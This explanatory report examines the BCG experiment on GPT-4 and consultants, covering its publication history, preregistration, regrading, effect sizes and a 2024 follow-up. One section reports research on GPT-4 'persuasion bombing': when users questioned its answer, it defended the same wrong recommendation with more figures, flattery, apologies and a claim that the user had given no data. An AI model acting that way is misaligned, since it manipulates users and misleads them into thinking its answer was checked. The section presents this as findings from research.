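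The overview may also have influenced the choice. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), by four of the researchers, says that participants "did not receive any different instructions about the work process with AI". This is hard to reconcile with the design, in which 125 of the 244 had taken the overview. Comparing the mix of cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators in the two groups would show whether the overview led people to delegate more. If so, that would help explain its apparent effect on correctness.

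Candelon and colleagues also argue that centaurs deepened their knowledge of business, cyborgs became better at working with AI, and self-automators did neither. Participants with GPT-4 averaged less than half an hour on the brand task, which seems too short to reveal much about lasting expertise.

### When users questioned GPT-4's answer

Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work and still chose the wrong brand. Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and three co-authors examined this problem in a second 2025 paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. They coded the persuasion techniques in GPT-4's replies to 72 consultants who had tried to check its answers.

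Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how GPT-4's replies changed as users kept questioning them. At first, GPT-4 supported its recommendation with more statistics and detail. If the user objected again, it apologised, praised the user's point and promised to be open, but kept the same recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to the user's feelings. In one reply, it told a user "You are correct in your assessment", and in another it suggested that the user had failed to provide any financial data.

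The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and it may explain why careful users could still go wrong. Someone who asks the model to check its answer and receives several paragraphs of figures may feel that the check has been done, even though the model has only produced more arguments for the same answer.

Downes argues that language models imitate how people respond when asked to "validate" an answer, which is often to defend it. This is a simpler explanation than the strategy the label suggests. The consultants chose when and how hard to push, so those who pushed hardest may have differed from the rest in other ways. To measure how much the replies changed people's minds, researchers could randomly assign some users to see GPT-4's defence and others to see only its first answer.

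The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. They also suggest that companies use separate AI systems to criticise a model's output. The centaurs' results fit the first suggestion, since centaurs relied more on their own analysis. However, the experiment did not assign participants to specific checking methods, so it cannot show which of these measures would have prevented the errors.

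## From working paper to journal article

The 2023 and 2026 versions of the paper report on the same consultants and answers. For the later version, the researchers changed how they graded the shoe task, how they described the experiment and which findings they put in the main text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Date of the working paper on SSRN, an online archive of research papers |
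| 18 September 2023 | Release of the working paper, by the authors' later account |
| 21 September 2023 | BCG's own article for executives |
| 22 September 2023 | Date on the revised working paper |
| 18 December 2025 | *Organization Science* receives the manuscript |
| 27 January 2026 | The journal accepts it |
| 11 March 2026 | The journal publishes it online |

The first date comes from the SSRN citation in beSpacific's *Field Experimental Evidence of the Effects of AI on Knowledge Worker Productivity*, and the second from the acknowledgements in the 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Both can be correct if the paper was finished on the 15th and released three days later. Mollick announced in One Useful Thing that the paper was "out today", but this does not show whether anyone could read it before the 18th.

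The journal accepted *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* 40 days after first receiving it, according to the paper's first page. The authors had returned a revised manuscript on 23 January 2026, four days before the acceptance. These dates do not show whether the paper had already been through review, at this journal or another. The authors mention no version between September 2023 and the submission, although they had presented the work at universities and at companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

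The journal's publisher, INFORMS (2026), lists the article in volume 37, issue 2, pages 403–423. The editor's introduction to the issue, *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (Organization Science, 2026), presents it as the lead article and "one of the most important papers on AI and work" in recent years.

### What the preregistration fixed, and what it left out

The researchers preregistered the experiment on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where scientists register study plans, under the identifier ytaev. They say the preregistration set out the experiment's structure, its three conditions, the outcomes and the main methods of analysis.

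Preregistering measures makes it harder to report only the flattering results. The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that the preregistered quality measures included a human grade and a GPT-4 grade for each of the 18 shoe questions. The researchers estimated the effect of GPT-4 on all 36 measures in three ways, with different adjustments for participants' characteristics. All 108 estimates showed a statistically significant gain.

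According to a note in the 2026 version, the preregistered plan did not include the "jagged frontier" idea or a detailed description of the tasks. The preregistration therefore supports the paper's performance results better than its claim about a frontier. The researchers had committed to comparing people with and without GPT-4 on stated outcomes, so the gain on the shoe task and the loss on the Kleding case are results of a planned comparison. The plan contains no prediction that tasks of similar apparent difficulty would fall on opposite sides of a frontier.

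The researchers may still have thought of the boundary before seeing the results. They say they pretested both sets of tasks and placed them on either side of it before the experiment began, but readers cannot confirm this from the plan because it does not describe the tasks in detail.

The BCG experiment is better read as an illustration of the jagged frontier than as a test of it. A direct test would need many tasks. Researchers could ask consultants how hard each one looked, predict where GPT-4 would help or harm, and compare the predictions with the results. The experiment had one set of tasks on each side of the frontier, and although the researchers designed them to be similarly complex, neither version of the paper reports how hard participants thought they were. The 2026 version adds a note that its drawing of the frontier does not depict specific tasks or measured effects.

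In 2023, the authors offered the plan on request and promised to make it public once a journal accepted the paper or the OSF embargo ended, whichever came first. It should therefore have been public by January 2026, but it is unclear whether it was released, and the journal article gives neither a link nor the identifier. A public copy would show whether the original reward scheme included the penalty for the bottom 5%, which appears only in the 2026 version.

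### Why the quality gain fell from 40% to 32%

The researchers reported an average quality gain of about 40% in the 2023 version and 32% in the 2026 version. The results for completion, speed and correctness did not change, because none of them depends on the grades for the shoe answers.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders per answer | 2 | 3 |
| Control average | 4.10 | 4.38 |
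| GPT-only average | 5.66 | 5.68 |
| GPT + overview average | 5.85 | 5.86 |
| Gain, GPT-only | 1.56 ÷ 4.10 = 38% | 1.31 ÷ 4.38 = 30% |
| Gain, GPT + overview | 1.75 ÷ 4.10 = 43% | 1.48 ÷ 4.38 = 34% |
| Average gain | about 40% | about 32% |

The averages for the two GPT-4 groups barely changed, while the control group's average rose by 0.28 points. That rise lowered the percentage because it both narrowed the gap between the groups and raised the number the researchers divided that gap by.

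If the researchers kept the original two grades for each answer and added a third, the added grades must have averaged roughly 4.9 for the control group and 5.8 for people with GPT-4 to produce the new averages, a gain of only about 18%. But the researchers may have replaced some of the original grades instead. In 2023, they described the graders as BCG staff or MBA students, while in 2026 they mention only MBA students.

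In either case, the later set of grades was more favorable to work done without AI. The design experts who regraded the answers found gains of 36% to 39%, so the lower figure may not be definitive. The size of the gain depends on who does the grading, though every group of graders preferred the work done with GPT-4. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gains in points were the same in both versions of the paper.

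The article does not explain the revision or mention the 40% reported in the working paper. The working paper's abstract included that figure, but the article's abstract refers only to "significantly improved quality".

By then, the older figure had spread widely. Mollick used it in his announcement, and Dell'Acqua repeated it to VentureBeat, which published its article nine days after the paper's release. A summary dated 28 April 2026, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), still gives a 40% gain. It also lists an effect size of 0.96 as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread between people. In the journal article, 0.96 is a rank-biserial correlation, and Cohen's d calculated from the article's averages would be about 3 for the same group. The summary therefore seems to combine the old percentage with a mislabelled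 number from the new version.

### How the description of the experiment changed

The researchers described the work in 2023 as two experiments, one for each set of tasks, but in 2026 they describe it as one experiment with two arms. The procedure was the same, and the main comparisons are still between conditions within each arm.

The journal article replaces the working paper's term "field experiment" with the more informative "laboratory-in-the-field experiment", although its title still includes "Field Experimental Evidence". In a typical field experiment, researchers change something in people's ordinary work and observe what follows. BCG's consultants instead did assigned tasks for fictitious companies, under time limits, on a platform built for the study. The researchers argue that their design went beyond a standard laboratory experiment because the participants' careers were at stake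 and BCG's leaders had helped to write the tasks. They acknowledge that the tasks lack some of the complexity of real work.

The abstract's definition of the frontier also changed. In 2023, it separated tasks that AI does easily from tasks beyond its abilities. In 2026, it separates tasks where AI's help improves people's work from tasks where it makes their work worse. If a model got a task wrong but everyone noticed the error and ignored the answer, the task would be beyond the model's abilities but wouldn't make anyone's work worse. The newer definition fits the experiment better, since the main outcomes measure what people submitted, with or without AI.

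Technology leaders have since used "jagged" mainly in the older sense. The 2026 version quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on "artificial jagged intelligence", his term for systems that make dramatic progress and still fail at trivial things. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says models become especially capable near subjects where a computer can check their answers during training. Both were describing what models can do by themselves, so their remarks show that the word caught on, but not how AI affects consultants.

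In the case arm, the researchers renamed the "recommendation quality" measure "subjective coherence quality", but the group averages stayed the same. The new name is clearer because a note could score well on this measure while recommending the wrong brand.

### What the journal article added and left out

The regrading by design experts was the largest addition. The researchers say they extended it to all 18 questions partly in response to feedback about how subjective their measures were. They also surveyed 11 of BCG's managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the tasks called on skills that matter for hiring, performance and promotion at the firm. Their answers are evidence that the tasks were realistic, but all 11 worked for the company that had helped design them.

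The new effect sizes are useful because they do not rely on percentages of a 1–10 grade. The rank-biserial correlation for quality is 0.87 for GPT-only and 0.96 for GPT + overview. It is calculated by pairing every person in a GPT-4 group with every person in the control group, then taking the share of pairs in which the person with GPT-4 scored higher minus the share in which they scored lower. A value of 0.87 means that the person with GPT-4 scored higher in about 93% of the pairs, and 0.96 means about 98%. The groups therefore overlapped very little, which readers could not tell from a 32% difference in averages.

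The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of tests grows, to check whether the number of comparisons could have produced false positives. All the main results remained significant. They also stated several limits more plainly, including the single task outside the frontier and possible bias in subjective grades.

Several findings from 2023 are absent from the main text of the article:

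- the descriptions of centaurs and cyborgs, for which a footnote now refers readers to a separate paper by Randazzo and colleagues
- the analysis of retainment
- the finding that people with GPT-4 produced more similar shoe ideas
- the 43% and 17% gains for the lower and upper halves of the group

The researchers did not necessarily abandon these findings, since the article's online appendix may contain some of them. The main text refers to parts A, B, E, F, G and H of the appendix for other material but does not mention C or D, the letters under which the 2023 version presented retainment and the similarity of ideas.

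The article's main text also drops the researchers' 2023 warning that firms might stop giving beginners the work that AI does well, leaving them with too little practice to become experts. The experiment had not tested this, so removing the warning does not weaken the results. The article's text does not include the 2023 disclosure that Lakhani advised BCG, and it is unclear whether he still held that role in 2026.

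### How BCG presented the results to executives

BCG published its article within days of the working paper and wrote it in the language of business strategy. The firm warned that generative AI can cause "significant value destruction" when people use it in the wrong way and for the wrong tasks. It also reported the loss on the Kleding case using the larger, relative figure of 23%.

The phrase "value destruction" is stronger than the data support. The experiment measured grades, speed and correct answers, and no client gained or lost money. A wrong recommendation to a real company could be expensive, depending on whether anyone caught the mistake before acting on it.

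The advice to avoid the wrong tasks is also harder to follow than it sounds. The researchers' central argument is that workers often cannot tell in advance which tasks those are. The Kleding note combined work from both sides of the frontier. An executive who took only BCG's warning from the study might draw up a list of approved uses for AI and miss this problem by simply approving or banning "client memos."

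### The 2024 experiment on unfamiliar work

In 2023, consultants had done work close to their usual jobs. In its next experiment, a 2024 study, the BCG Henderson Institute tested whether generative AI could help people do work beyond their existing skills. BCG gave 480 consultants tasks that would normally fall to a data scientist. They used a business version of ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a data analysis tool.

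Each consultant completed two of three short tasks:

- writing code in the programming language Python to merge and clean sets of data
- building a model to make predictions
- checking statistical analyses that ChatGPT had produced

BCG compared the results with those of 44 of its own data scientists, who worked without AI, so that it could measure how close a consultant with AI came to a specialist. The 2023 experiment had no such benchmark. Its shoe task could show that consultants did better with GPT-4 than without it, but not whether their work matched a professional shoe developer's.

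BCG chose tasks that would be hard for any consultant and that ChatGPT could not fully automate. The study therefore concerned the limits of the consultants' own skills as well as the model's. In the Kleding case, consultants decided for themselves whether to check GPT-4's answer, so a wrong choice of brand could mean that they had not checked it or that they had checked and missed the error. The 2024 checking task addressed this problem more directly because consultants were assigned to check.
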